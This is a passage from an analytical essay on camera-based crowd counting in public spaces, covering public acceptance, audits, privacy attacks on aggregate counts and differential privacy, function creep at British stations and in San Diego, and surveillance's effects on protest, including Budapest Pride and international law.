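*Les Français et les technologies de sécurité* (Farde, 2025) presents an OpinionWay survey of 3,438 people in France aged 18 to 75. They answered online between 18 and 26 June 2024, shortly before the Olympics, and the sample matched the population on age, sex, occupation and region. The preface describes massive public trust in security technologies, provided public bodies use them under strict rules.

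The survey is weak evidence about crowd counting. It covered many technologies, including biometrics, drones, sensors and "intelligent" video, and someone who trusts the police with a drone may still dislike being tracked through a station. Continuum Lab, a think tank for the security and justice professions, also co-commissioned it. RATP told the CNIL that passengers accepted its experiments fairly well, but RATP is not the best judge of its own trials.

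Yusaku Fujii, the Gunma University professor who ran the Japanese streetlight experiment, sets a more demanding test of acceptance. As Zorz describes it, people accept a system only if they say they do, their reason is that it has helped them or done them no harm, and they have not changed their behaviour because of it. Behaviour here includes the routes they take, the information they look for, what they say and whether they join assemblies. People who say yes because the cameras are unavoidable are resigned to them, which does not count as acceptance under this test.

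Fujii's own experiment does not pass this test. Residents gave positive opinions, but he did not measure whether they behaved differently. He expects few people to stay away if operators control the data properly, and proposes anonymous surveys to check. Those surveys would need to include people who have stopped coming, who are hard to reach if the researchers recruit on the street.

### Deciding collectively

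A public consultation can improve the rules before an operator installs anything, but organised groups have a large advantage. In the CNIL's 2022 consultation, RATP submitted a 15-page note with examples from its own projects, which few commuters could do. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government's *Progress of field test* describes a trial in which nine cameras analysed pedestrian and vehicle flow in the Akihabara shopping district. It reports favourable feedback from local stakeholders, but people who were only passing through had just as much reason to be asked.

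An elected council's vote can bind the operator, limit what the software does and set an end date. Some American cities already require such votes for surveillance technology. But commuters from other towns can't vote for the council, and a majority may approve cameras in a neighbourhood where its members don't live.

Decisions also go out of date when the software changes. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, complains in *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) that companies have added functions, such as detecting people who stand still, without any democratic decision. It also says the town of Suresnes let a company train its algorithms on residents. A vote to install cameras should not count as approval for either, so councils need to vote on each new function.

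Cameras could also require independent approval. CNCDH (2024), France's national human rights commission, wants the prefect, the state's local representative, to authorise cameras only if the departmental video surveillance commission agrees. This would let the departmental commission block cameras, but it would not let individuals refuse to be filmed.

Public registers help people find out where cameras are already in use. The EDPB encourages operators to put cameras on online maps, and an activist's forum post, *Plainte collective CNIL*, argues that cities may be legally obliged to publish such a map. The EDPB's guidelines give this argument limited support, since they also say that an operator need not reveal a camera's position if it is clear which area is monitored. A map could help someone avoid the cameras if another route exists. It would be much more useful if it also listed the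 software, its purpose and everyone who receives the results, because a camera looks the same on a map whether it counts people or tracks them.

Registers depend on operators telling the truth, and Fujii has proposed spot audits to catch those who don't. He designed the audits for streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously, far more than counting requires. Gunma University (2026) lists the aims as finding missing people and deterring street crime.

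In his scheme, as Zorz explains, each city runs its AI behind a firewall managed by an independent "Recorder". Before any result leaves, the operator declares which cameras and times the result covers and what it is for. The Recorder checks the declaration against the rules and logs its decision in a hard-to-alter record, but it cannot see the result. An operator could therefore claim to be looking for a missing child and use the footage for something else. Unannounced audits are supposed to catch this by comparing declarations with what the operator released.

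Fujii wants the expected penalty to exceed the gain from misuse. If p is the chance of getting caught, S the penalty and B the benefit, this means

p × S > B

If audits catch one misuse in 50 and each misuse is worth €10,000 to the operator, the penalty must be above €500,000 to deter misuse. An effective fine is harder to set for a city that secretly passes on the turnout at a march, because the benefit is political and taxpayers would pay the fine. Fujii's scheme also includes criminal liability and public disclosure, which would probably deter the city more effectively.

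Audits would give people some assurance that the operator keeps its promises, but they would not let people refuse to be counted, and they would not help if the rules were unfair. Zorz also notes that an operator who bypassed the firewall would leave no record, and that the operators could come to influence the Recorder that oversees them.

Regulators can already inspect how public bodies use these systems. The CNIL inspected the French interior ministry and several municipalities over their use of video analysis software such as BriefCam (CNIL, 2024). La Quadrature du Net argues that new systems appear too quickly for the CNIL to keep up, which is a good reason to make operators register them before switching them on.

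## Can a counting system be kept from identifying and tracking people?

Several technical safeguards can stop outsiders from identifying or following people through a counting system. They do much less to restrain the operator, who can usually change the software. At British railway stations, on the London Underground and in San Diego, operators or police found further uses for cameras that officials had introduced for safety or traffic.

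### Edge processing, deletion and poorer images

Edge processing keeps the video in or beside the camera, so it protects against someone who intercepts the feed or breaks into a central archive. *Head Count* (Marzani, van Ede and colleagues, 2026) mentions one such system, Cerberus, which detects faces on the camera, discards each frame and exports only counts. But whoever administers the camera can usually set the same computer to send pictures as well.

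Deleting images immediately protects against later searches, because a thief, a curious employee or a detective with a warrant will find none. Deletion does not prevent live identification, since software can compare a face with a watchlist in the fraction of a second beforehand. An operator could therefore truthfully promise to delete every frame and still run facial recognition.

Poorer images are a stronger safeguard against the operator. If a camera spreads 640 pixels across a platform 20 metres wide, each metre gets 32 pixels and a face 15 centimetres wide gets about five. That may be enough to mark a head, but it is far too few for reliable face recognition, and no software update can recover detail that the camera never captured. Thermal and depth sensors offer similar protection. They can still follow a body while it stays in view, and staff may find it harder to check an alert visually.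 But to get recognisable faces, the operator would have to replace the hardware, which costs money and is easier for others to notice.

Many operators will not want to do this, since they already own ordinary cameras and want to reuse them. None of these measures protects the counts after they leave the system.

### Can totals reveal one person's movements?

The best-known evidence that counts can be used to track people comes from mobile phones. In *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) started with the number of users each mast served in each time slot, the kind of figures that phone companies publish. They treated every unit in those totals as an unnamed person and tried to link that person's positions over time.

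At night they assumed that people mostly stay put. During the day they assumed that people keep moving as they were:

predicted next position = current position + (current position − previous position)

An algorithm then assigned everyone to the places available in the next time slot, choosing the assignment with the smallest total distance from the predictions. Finally, they linked the days by matching similar routines.

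Xu and colleagues recovered 73 to 91% of users' paths in two Chinese datasets of 15,500 and 100,000 users. The paths had no names attached, but in the larger dataset, the five masts a user visited most singled out more than 95% of people. Someone who knew where a person lived and worked could probably pick out that person's path.

These figures now look too high for ordinary data. D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, rebuilt the attack because the original code and data were not public. Even after improving it, they reached at most 54% on GPS records from Beijing and 32% on taxis in Porto. They may have underestimated the attack, because their datasets were small (about 40 people in Beijing and 197 taxis in Porto) and had many gaps they needed to fill. Still, the attack seems to depend heavily on regular and complete records.

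An attacker may only want to know whether the totals include one person's data. Finding this out is called membership inference. In *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017) tested this attack on records from London's Oyster travel cards. They chose a target, calculated hourly station totals for many random groups with and without that person, and trained a classifier to tell which totals included the target. They then tested the classifier on new totals and scored it on a scale where 0.5 is as good as guessing and 1 is perfect.

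The results depended greatly on what the attacker already knew:

| Attacker's prior knowledge | People in each total | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Movements of 1,100 travellers, including the target | 100 | 0.83 |
| Earlier totals for the same groups, and whether the target was in them | 9,500 | 0.99 |
| Earlier totals for different groups, and whether the target was in them | 1,000 | Close to guessing |

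Commuters were easier to find than San Francisco taxis, which follow less regular routes.

The first of these attacks required the movements of 1,100 travellers, which few people have, so companies could dismiss it. Guan, Cretu and colleagues (2024) removed that requirement in *A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data*. They used the published totals to generate artificial travellers and trained the classifier on those, so the attacker needed to know only some of the target's own movements. The attack scored 0.99 on unprotected totals for 1,000 people.

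### Do these attacks work on camera counts?

None of these experiments used camera counts, and path recovery would probably work poorly on them. D'Silva and colleagues explain that the attack needs totals for every place at every time step, covering the same people throughout, with nobody missing. A phone network can come close to meeting these conditions, but cameras in a few city squares cannot, because people walk out of view and others replace them. The night-time step would also fail, since a station camera does not record where passengers sleep.

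Counting errors make it harder to work out from a count whether a particular person was present. If a camera is off by 10 people in 110, the error hides one person's presence. But this protection is accidental, and it is likely to be weakest in nearly empty places, where one person is easiest to spot.

Membership inference is a more realistic worry. Hourly totals of people touching in and out at each station are close to what a metro could publish with a counting camera at every gate. But Pyrgelis and colleagues used only the 10,000 most active cards out of about 4 million, and a real gate count would mix those regulars with everyone else. Finding someone in a station's count may also reveal less than finding them in a phone dataset that covers only patients with some illness, which would show that they are ill. The count would show that they used the station, and the attacker has to know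 a good part of their movements already.

The risk is greater in a closed place where the same people come every day, such as an office or school, especially if the operator publishes movements between cameras. Researchers should test the attacks on counts from such a place, because the phone results are not enough to determine how large the risk is.

### Adding noise to published counts

The standard defence is differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect what is published. Guan and colleagues give the usual definition. Let M be a method with some randomness in it that turns data into published figures. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

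Pr(M(D₁) is in S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D₂) is in S)

So adding or removing one record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection.

The operator can achieve this for a count by adding a random positive or negative number from the Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero. The average size of the noise is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one record can change the figures.

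At the village station where a single passenger catches the train at 5:10, one journey changes the count by 1, so with ε = 1 the average size of the noise is also 1. The operator might publish 0 or 2 instead of the true count of 1. If a neighbour initially thinks it equally likely that the passenger travelled or stayed at home, she can be at most 73% sure either way after seeing this one figure, because e / (1 + e) = 0.73. The same noise would hardly matter in a count of 110 people on a platform.

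*Sub-optimal Learning in Meta-Classifier Attacks* (2024) explains that privacy losses add up over repeated releases. Five daily figures with ε = 1 have a combined ε of 5, which could make the neighbour 99% sure whether the man was away all week. To keep the combined ε at 1 for the week, the operator needs to add noise with an average size of 5 to each figure. Over a year of 250 working days, the noise in each figure needs an average size of 250. That would matter little at a terminus with 10,000 passengers an hour, but it would make the village station's figures useless.

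The operator therefore has to decide whether to protect one visit, all of a person's visits in a day, or everything they do in the dataset. Protecting one visit needs the least noise, but Guan and colleagues found that their attack scored above 0.9 against it with ε = 1. The attack scored 0.84 on phone records even when the attacker knew only a random tenth of the target's visits. They argue that only strong protection for a whole day or a person's whole record is effective, and that few organisations use it. They also found that hiding small counts gave inadequate protection. This may work for one figure from the village station, but not for months of figures from many places.

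Noise seems to work better against path recovery. *Differentially Private Aggregated Mobility Data Publication Using Moving Characteristics* (2019) reports that, in a test on artificial data, noise cut the share of correctly recovered paths from about 61% to between 10% and 20%.

Adding noise to the published counts protects people from those who see only that version, but not from the operator, who still has the true counts. It also does little to hide a group. If 400 people leave a mosque on Friday, noise with an average size of 5 leaves the attendance fairly clear.

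Safety alarms should use the true count, since even a small error can matter near the alarm threshold. The operator can show the true figure to platform staff and add noise before publishing it.

### Counting the same people in two places

Some operators want to know how many people walked from one place to another. They used to get this from phones, which broadcast a fixed number when searching for Wi-Fi, but phones now change that number at random. Marzani and colleagues, at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, propose using faces instead, in a system that is supposed to count people without letting anyone identify them.

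Suppose the operator wants to know how many people seen by camera A also appear at camera B. The system works as follows:

1. Each camera detects a face, and a neural network converts it into a descriptor, a list of numbers. Two pictures of the same person give similar lists, though rarely identical ones.
2. A method called SimHash turns the list into a string of 0s and 1s. It treats the list as a point in space, draws random planes through that space, and records which side of each plane the point is on. With 128 planes, the string has 128 bits.
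3. A fuzzy extractor corrects small differences between strings. From camera A's string, it makes a secret key and some public helper data. Camera B gets the helper data and can use it to reproduce the key if its own string is close enough. With a tolerance of 20%, up to 25 of the 128 bits can differ.
4. Each camera enters its keys in a Bloom filter, a row of positions that all start at 0. Each key sets a few positions to 1, and different keys can set the same position.
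5. The cameras encrypt their filters and send them to a server. They use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. The server multiplies the two filters position by position and adds up the results, which gives the number of positions set to 1 in both.
6. An authorised client decrypts this total and estimates how many people the cameras have in common.

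The cameras delete the face images and, at the end of each period, typically five minutes, their unencrypted filters.

If a filter has m positions, each key sets k of them, and t positions end up as 1, the estimated number of people is

c = −(m / k) × ln(1 − t / m)

With 1,000 positions, four per key and 330 set to 1, the formula gives about 100 people. Comparing cameras requires a much larger filter. If A and B each saw 100 people and had nobody in common, about 109 positions would be set to 1 in both filters by chance, and the formula would give 29 shared people. With 100,000 positions, it would give fewer than one.

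Marzani and colleagues tested only the fuzzy extractor stage, on photographs of 130 people in varied poses and lighting. They gave four pictures of each person to camera A and four to camera B. With 128 bits and a tolerance of 10%, camera B reproduced the right key for 29% of people. At a tolerance of 20% it succeeded for 95% of people, and at 25% for 99%, with almost no false matches.

This is promising, but matching people in a station is much harder. With the test's 130 people, there are about 17,000 ways to match someone with the wrong person. With 10,000 people at each camera, there are about 100 million, so an error rate too small to show up in the test could produce many false matches. The system also needs visible faces, and in a packed crowd a camera may capture mostly the tops and backs of heads.

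The system may also have privacy weaknesses. Someone with the helper data, the software and a photograph of a particular person could probably check whether the photograph reproduces one of camera A's keys, which would suggest that the person had been there. The client's private key could also decrypt the filters, so the client and the server must not work together. Marzani and colleagues encrypt the filters because an attacker could otherwise check them for known people, but they do not test either attack.

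The more basic objection is that the system processes everyone's face to protect their privacy. It needs cameras that can capture recognisable faces and software that can compare them, even though it discards the results quickly. Marzani and colleagues acknowledge that camera systems introduce privacy concerns. Their design is clearly better than storing a face template for every passer-by, so it may be a good choice for an operator that needs to count people across places. A crush alarm needs only the current density on the platform, so an operator that installed the Twente system for that purpose would be collecting faces unnecessarily.

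### How a software change turns counting into recognition

Function creep is the use of a system for purposes beyond those it was introduced for. It takes little engineering with counting cameras, because a face recognition program can use the same images if they are sharp enough. The operator can install that program without changing the cameras or the sign on the wall.

A specialised counting network cannot recognise anyone by itself, because it outputs only a density map or a set of head positions. General vision-language models are not limited to these outputs. Farazi and colleagues warn that the one underlying their crowd counter keeps the face-recognition and re-identification abilities from its original training, even when it is used only for counting. An operator might be able to use those abilities by typing a different question. Farazi and colleagues did not test how well the abilities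 survived training on crowd photographs.

They suggest removing the parts of the model that help it identify people, or training a small dedicated model to copy only its counting. The small model seems safer, because it is hard to prove that a large one has lost an ability. An operator who only wants numbers also has little reason to use a large model. In their comparison, a specialised network with 0.81 million parameters (adjustable values) was about as accurate on the ShanghaiTech A photographs as their 7-billion-parameter model working alone.

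Governments can also expand the permitted uses by changing the law. France widened its law on algorithmic cameras, and Hungary allowed facial recognition against people attending Pride. The next three cases needed no new law.

### Network Rail's station trials

Network Rail runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure and several of its largest stations. Cisco's *Managed Stations Service Realisation Report* (2023) describes trials at six of these stations, including London Waterloo, Leeds and Glasgow Central. The main aims were to detect trespassers, crowded platforms and the causes of accidents. The cameras used a form of edge processing, detecting people and vehicles on the device and sending their positions to an analysis service.

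At the ticket gates, the software counted people who crossed a virtual line in the image. It was only about 50 to 60% accurate compared with manual counts. Staff had little use for the numbers because the gates already counted passengers.

One camera at each station, generally the one at the gates, also had a function called "Demographics". When people crossed the line, the system took a snapshot and sent it to Amazon's Rekognition software, which estimated their sex, age range and emotion. Cisco suggested using the emotion data to measure customer satisfaction and the demographic data to increase advertising and retail revenue. So although the system analysed images on the camera for one purpose, it sent pictures of passengers to an outside company for another. Cisco could not check the accuracy of the results because it could not tell which images had gone to Amazon, and an outside auditor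 would have had the same problem.

Police also used the system at Reading, where the software picked out people with bicycles so that officers investigating thefts could go straight to the relevant video. Cisco reported that bicycle theft fell by 72% in a year and that courts convicted 13 people. This was probably a real benefit to passengers, though a fall at one station does not prove that the cameras caused it. The police use also required searchable recordings, which a crowding alarm does not need.

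The public learned about the analysis through freedom of information requests. Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) presented the civil liberties group's findings, and the journalist James O'Malley obtained documents of his own. He listed eight large stations and two small rural ones where Network Rail had run or was running tests.

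Network Rail then denied analysing emotions, according to The Independent's *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers’ emotions*. It admitted sending images to Amazon to estimate age and gender, and said that this part of the programme had ended. However, according to Security Today, the head of Purple Transform, a company working on the trials, told Wired that emotion recognition had been discontinued during the tests and that the system stored no images while it was active. This is hard to reconcile with the denial because it implies that emotion recognition had been in use. Railnews (2024) reported a complaint about alleged breaches of data protection law. The regulator does not seem to have published a decision on it.

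### Transport for London's Willesden Green trial

In 2021, Transport for London began exploring "smart station" technology at Willesden Green Underground station with the telecoms company Virgin Media O2. It presented safety and security as its priorities. The live trial ran from October 2022 to September 2023. Big Brother Watch's *London Underground uses AI to monitor commuters’ behaviour in a new trail* (2024) reports that the software detected wheelchairs, prams and bicycles, and monitored passengers' behaviour.

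The software also looked for people who avoided paying. Transport for London was open about this part, and Time Out (2023) reported that the agency planned to extend fare-evasion detection to more stations. The agency's director of security insisted that the software was not a facial recognition tool.

Wired published a much fuller account in February 2024, based on public records. The trial tested 11 algorithms and issued more than 44,000 alerts, 19,000 of which went to station staff, as Techdirt's *Transport For London Adds AI To Its Cameras To Bust Fare Jumpers* explains. Wired also reported that the system blurred faces at first, but about halfway through the trial Transport for London decided to unblur the faces of suspected fare dodgers and keep those images for longer.

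That change matters more than whether the software recognised faces. The operator could turn blurring off, and did so for some passengers when it wanted to identify them. The software also wrongly flagged children as suspects when they walked closely behind their parents, according to City AM's *Facial recognition trial at London Bridge flags children in early tests*.

A six-month pilot of live facial recognition later began at London Bridge station. The system compares passengers' faces with a watchlist of people wanted for serious offences. City AM describes it as a separate system with its own algorithm, so the pilot is not evidence that anyone converted the Willesden Green software.

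### San Diego's streetlights

San Diego approved a network of sensor-equipped streetlights in 2016 and eventually installed more than 3,000. City officials promoted them as a way to save energy and collect data on traffic, parking and pedestrians. Computers in the lights analysed the video and sent on the results, but the lights also kept the recordings for about five days before overwriting them.

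In 2018, police investigating a killing realised that a nearby streetlight might have recorded it. They later used streetlight video in well over a hundred investigations. Many residents found out only in 2019, through local news coverage and public meetings, and community groups began campaigning for rules on surveillance technology.

The police needed only access to the stored video, without adding facial recognition or changing the counting software. The counts did not require keeping that video, and if the system had deleted each frame after analysis, the police would have had no video to request.

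The mayor ordered the sensors switched off in September 2020, and the city council passed a surveillance ordinance in 2022. A year later, the council approved 500 streetlight cameras with number-plate readers, this time explicitly for the police.

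## Does crowd monitoring deter people from protesting?

Surveillance makes some people less willing to protest, but researchers do not seem to have measured how much of that effect, if any, comes from counting alone. A system that only counts could still deter people, because marchers cannot tell what a camera does with their images.

### Why a counting camera might keep people away

The most obvious reason crowd monitoring would deter people from protesting is fear of being identified. A teacher who wants to join a march may worry that the police will fine her or that her school will find out. If the cameras on the route only produce density maps, her worry is mistaken, but she can't tell that by looking at them, and often she can't tell from the sign either.

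Her decision therefore depends on what she believes about the cameras. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that they recognise faces, and that a marcher they recognise has a 20% chance of a €500 fine. The expected cost of going is 0.1 × 0.2 × €500 = €10. If a news story makes her think the chance of facial recognition is 90%, the expected cost rises to €90, even though the cameras have not changed. An operator that only counts people can lose her trust because of what other operators do.

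A promise not to identify anyone reassures a potential protester only if they expect it to last. At Willesden Green station, Transport for London at first blurred people's faces but later unblurred those of suspected fare dodgers.

A protester may also fear what the police will do with the crowd measurements. An alert for high density or sudden movement could bring officers to break up the march, even if they don't know anybody's name. Police can also use cameras to look for a pretext to arrest someone. ICNL (2023), a legal organisation that works on civic freedoms, describes how police in Phoenix followed the leaders of a peaceful Black Lives Matter protest for hours with cameras, number-plate readers and drones, watching for something like a step off the pavement into the road.

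Monitoring might reassure other people. A father who is afraid of a crowd crush may be more willing to bring his children if stewards are watching the density. Studies of surveillance and protest have mostly looked at fear of identification and punishment, so there is little evidence about fear of dispersal or this kind of reassurance.

### What activists describe

The most detailed accounts come from interviews. *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. All had experienced or strongly suspected government surveillance, and all worked to hold their governments to account, for example as journalists, human rights defenders or opposition politicians.

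Most interviewees described censoring themselves, avoiding people they thought the state was watching, and losing trust in colleagues. One Zimbabwean activist had given up on big demonstrations and organised small ones among trusted friends instead. Others had stopped using phones to organise. Some would meet only people vouched for by someone they trusted, which makes it hard for a movement to grow.

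These accounts are good evidence that surveillance can damage political organising, but they provide little evidence about counting cameras. The activists feared torture and forced disappearance, and they traced much of their mistrust to suspected informers, who can infiltrate planning meetings in a way that a camera over a square can't. The choice of interviewees could also have biased the findings in either direction. Murray and colleagues looked for people with experience of surveillance, who probably feel its effects more than most. But anyone whom surveillance had frightened out of politics altogether would have been unlikely to take part.

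Murray and colleagues also cite British research on anti-fracking protests, a setting closer to that of a European city. Police filming discouraged local people who supported the protesters' camp, and landowners who had let protesters camp on their land withdrew their support after police contacted them. The officers were visibly filming a small group, which is more personal than measuring crowd density with a rooftop camera.

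People also adapt in ways that a headcount would miss. *‘I started seeing shadows everywhere’* (Stevens, Fussey and Murray, 2023), a companion study of Zimbabwe, describes varied effects. The larger study draws on it to argue that people often change how they act instead of just choosing whether to attend. Someone might still march but leave her placard behind, or avoid standing next to a well-known activist.

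Murray and colleagues think the effect of one surveillance technique can't be separated from the effects of others, because states use many together. That is reasonable for Uganda and Zimbabwe, but a city council deciding whether to install counting cameras needs to know the effect of the cameras alone.

### Experiments and surveys

Interviews leave open what people would have done without surveillance. An experiment can deal with this by telling randomly chosen groups different things.

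Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, surveyed 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. The students filled in paper questionnaires, since an online survey might itself have made them cautious. They read about a university that moved students into worse rooms without refunding the difference in rent. The students in the scenario were considering a complaint to the Ministry of Education, and those who joined risked interrogation and a mark on their record.

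The main analysis covers 353 students, who answered the same questions before and after learning about surveillance. One group read that the university monitored students digitally, another that it used informers, and a third that it did not know who took part. The results for the first two groups, compared with the third, were:

| Outcome | Average answer | Effect of digital surveillance | Effect of informers |
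|---|---|---|---|
| Own willingness to join, from 1 to 4 | 2.3 | −0.28 | Negative, not statistically significant |
| Share of the hall expected to join | 43.7% | −15.8 points | −17.9 points |
| Trust in other students, from 0 to 10 | 6.1 | −0.6 | −1.4 |

The effect on expected turnout is much larger than the effect on the students' own willingness. Xu's further analysis suggests that surveillance put students off mainly by making them think others would stay away. This could matter a great deal for a real protest, because a small crowd is less persuasive and leaves each participant more exposed. If a few people fear the cameras, others may stay at home because they expect a poor turnout.

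The experiment has serious limits as evidence about cameras. The "protest" was an online complaint and the surveillance was online monitoring. This online scenario had almost no effect on willingness to voice discontent in front of fellow students. The comparison group was told that the university did not know who took part, so the experiment mostly tested the effect of being identified. A counting system that works as promised would leave protesters unidentified, much like that comparison group.

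The study also measured intentions rather than behavior. A student might say she would not join a protest and then go because her roommates do, or say she would join and then lose her nerve. Xu argues that the general population would be deterred more than students, who are unusually active in politics. That may be true, but students may also be easier to deter because they have a degree at stake, which most people in a street march do not.

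In addition to the experiment, Xu compared answers to a national survey of nearly 11,000 people that was under way when explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people in August 2015. Online surveillance and censorship in China increased about tenfold after the explosions. People who answered just after them were less confident about speaking freely and petitioning the government than those who answered just before. The disaster itself could have shaken their confidence, although Xu found that people also felt less secure in provinces with more surveillance capacity.

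Research in democracies has focused on the internet. Festic, Buchi and colleagues ran a field experiment with a representative sample and found that online data tracking caused self-censorship. Being one of thousands gives people in a crowd some protection that people reading a website alone at home don't have.

The effect may also change with time. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, argue that surveillance makes Chinese citizens follow everyday rules more closely at first, but that the effect fades as they get used to being watched and reassess the risk. If protest works the same way, a single experiment could overstate the long-term effect of cameras. The effect is less likely to fade for people who face arrest.

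### Cameras and protests in Chinese cities

Records of actual protests don't depend on what people say they intend to do. Of the studies using such records, *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, presented at a conference in August 2026, comes closest to separating the effect of cameras from that of identification. It used computer vision to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images from 577,637 places in China, compared the cameras' locations with those of 136,330 protests, and used government purchasing data to determine which cities had facial recognition.

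Cities with more facial recognition capacity had fewer protests, especially where cameras were densest. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on how many protests a city had. Fewer protests took place within 200 metres of the most heavily monitored spots, and there was some sign that protesters moved to places 200 to 400 metres away. Researchers found no effect beyond 400 metres.

This suggests that cameras may move a protest nearby without preventing it, and that most of the deterrent effect comes from identifying people. That is encouraging for systems that only count. But the study looked at ordinary surveillance cameras, and Chinese protesters have good reason to suspect that any camera can recognise them. The null result for cameras could also be misleading, because a city that expects unrest may install more of them, which would hide a deterrent effect.

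Protests can decline for reasons other than fear. Facial recognition can help police find organisers and stop them before anyone else hears about the protest. *Preventing Collective Action Through Digital Surveillance* (Population Studies and Training Center, 2026) describes another explanation, from the sociologist Han Zhang. Chinese cities employ "grid workers" to watch over neighbourhoods and settle disputes. Using 51,611 procurement contracts, Zhang and his team found fewer protests in cities that digitally tracked these workers to make sure they did their rounds. Citizens there may have protested less because an official had dealt with their complaint or pressured them in person.

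Just Tech's *Under Watchful Eyes* similarly reports that complaints were less likely to escalate into unrest where there were more human surveillance agents, but not where there were more cameras. However, it also links digital surveillance to fewer protests overall, which is hard to reconcile with the street-view study's finding that cameras had no citywide effect.

None of these studies compares cameras that count people with cameras that recognise them while keeping everything else the same, so the Zimbabwean interviews and the Chinese experiment don't prove that density maps keep people at home. Counting cameras may still deter protest, because a marcher who wrongly believes that a camera recognises her has the same reason to stay away as one who is right. If mistaken belief is the main problem, sensors that visibly cannot capture a face, such as low-resolution thermal ones, should deter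 fewer people than ordinary cameras with a sign promising not to identify anyone.

### Budapest Pride

In March 2025, Hungary's parliament amended the assembly law so that police could ban gatherings that depicted homosexuality or transgender identity. Anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of up to 200,000 forints, about €500. Hungary also gave police the means to identify the people who attended.

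The same package let police use automated facial recognition for any petty offence, as HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026) explains. Amnesty International Hungary, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and four other groups said the obvious aim was to scare people away from the Pride marches in Budapest and Pécs.

Police banned the Budapest march, but it became the largest Pride in Hungary's history. Robson (2026), in *Hungary votes to scrap key Orbán-era anti-LGBTQ+ measures*, gives an estimate of a quarter of a million people and notes that police did not intervene. The organisers estimated 350,000 to 400,000.

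The turnout shows that a threat of facial recognition and fines does not always prevent a large protest, but it does not show that nobody was afraid. The ban turned Pride into a protest against the government and drew people who might not have come otherwise, while others may have stayed at home because they could not risk being recognised. A foreign student on a temporary visa, for example, had more to lose than a Hungarian pensioner.

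A year later, after a change of government, the Budapest Pride march took place without restrictions and drew tens of thousands of people (Lavers, 2026, *Tens of thousands participate in post-Orbán Budapest Pride march*). Comparing turnout at the two marches cannot isolate the effect of the facial recognition threat, because the threat arrived together with a political conflict. Turnout alone would suggest that the threat attracts marchers. Before-and-after comparisons of other protests have the same weakness whenever surveillance and political conflict arrive together.

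After the march, prosecutors charged Budapest's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and Géza Buzás-Hábel, who had organised the banned Pride in Pécs. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the provision of Hungary's child protection law behind the ban violated EU law, and prosecutors then dropped both cases.

The ban was still in force when police allowed the June 2026 march. In Népszava's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot* (2026), Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, said he suspected that police had followed the prime minister's instructions in 2025 and had changed course because the government changed. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, said police could have allowed the 2025 march under the existing rules, according to RTL's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát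 is megvitatná a kormány* (2026). If they are right, people's freedom to march depended more on who was in power than on the text of the law.

In October 2026 parliament voted by 139 to 51 to rewrite the child protection law, according to Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026). Meduza's *Hungary’s parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ ‘propaganda’ restrictions* (2026) reports that human rights advocates still wanted a review of other discriminatory provisions from the Orbán years. This change does not by itself remove the wider power to use facial recognition, which is in separate legislation. The six groups had asked parliament to restore the earlier wording and then consult the public on how serious an offence must be before police may use the technology.

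This case is relevant to whether people can rely on a promise that cameras will only count them, although it did not involve crowd counting. If a city had installed cameras in 2024 intending only to count people, the new law would have given police a reason to demand any video the city still had a year later. Someone deciding whether to march past a camera has to consider how future governments might use the video, as well as how the current operator might.

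### How international law protects a crowd

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects peaceful assembly. The UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor the covenant, interpreted this right in General Comment 37 (2020). The comment is the most authoritative reading of the covenant, which binds most countries, but it is not itself binding.

The committee rejected the idea that people give up their privacy by gathering in public. It said facial recognition and other technologies that can pick individuals out of a crowd may infringe that privacy. It also said people should generally be allowed to take part anonymously, including by wearing masks, unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest.

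These passages are about identification, so they apply only weakly to a system that keeps only totals. Under a broader rule, any information that authorities gather about assemblies must meet international standards, and they may never gather it to intimidate or harass participants or people thinking of taking part. A police force that put up counting cameras to frighten marchers would break this rule even if the cameras identified nobody, though the motive would be difficult to prove.

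The comment also limits what police may do with a count. It allows a cap on numbers only when the cap is clearly linked to a legitimate ground such as public safety, for example the capacity of a bridge or stadium. It reserves dispersal for exceptional cases, such as when an assembly is no longer peaceful or there is clear evidence of an imminent threat of serious violence. A high density reading does not seem enough by itself to justify ending a peaceful march. Police could more easily justify opening a side street or holding back new arrivals, which would also do more to prevent a crush.

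The UN's *Model Protocol for Law Enforcement Officials to Promote and Protect Human Rights in the Context of Peaceful Protests* (2024) turns human rights principles into practical guidance for police. Clément Voule, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of assembly, prepared it with the UN's human rights and crime offices. Under the protocol, police have a duty to help protests take place, and any surveillance should have a legal basis and be necessary and proportionate. Counting can help police fulfil this duty, since they need a rough idea of numbers to close roads and send enough ambulances, but they rarely need to know who is there.

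The European Court of Human Rights dealt with cameras and protest in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted activist. Police found pictures of him with it on a public Telegram channel, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles, roughly €280, for not giving notice of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly assembled object".

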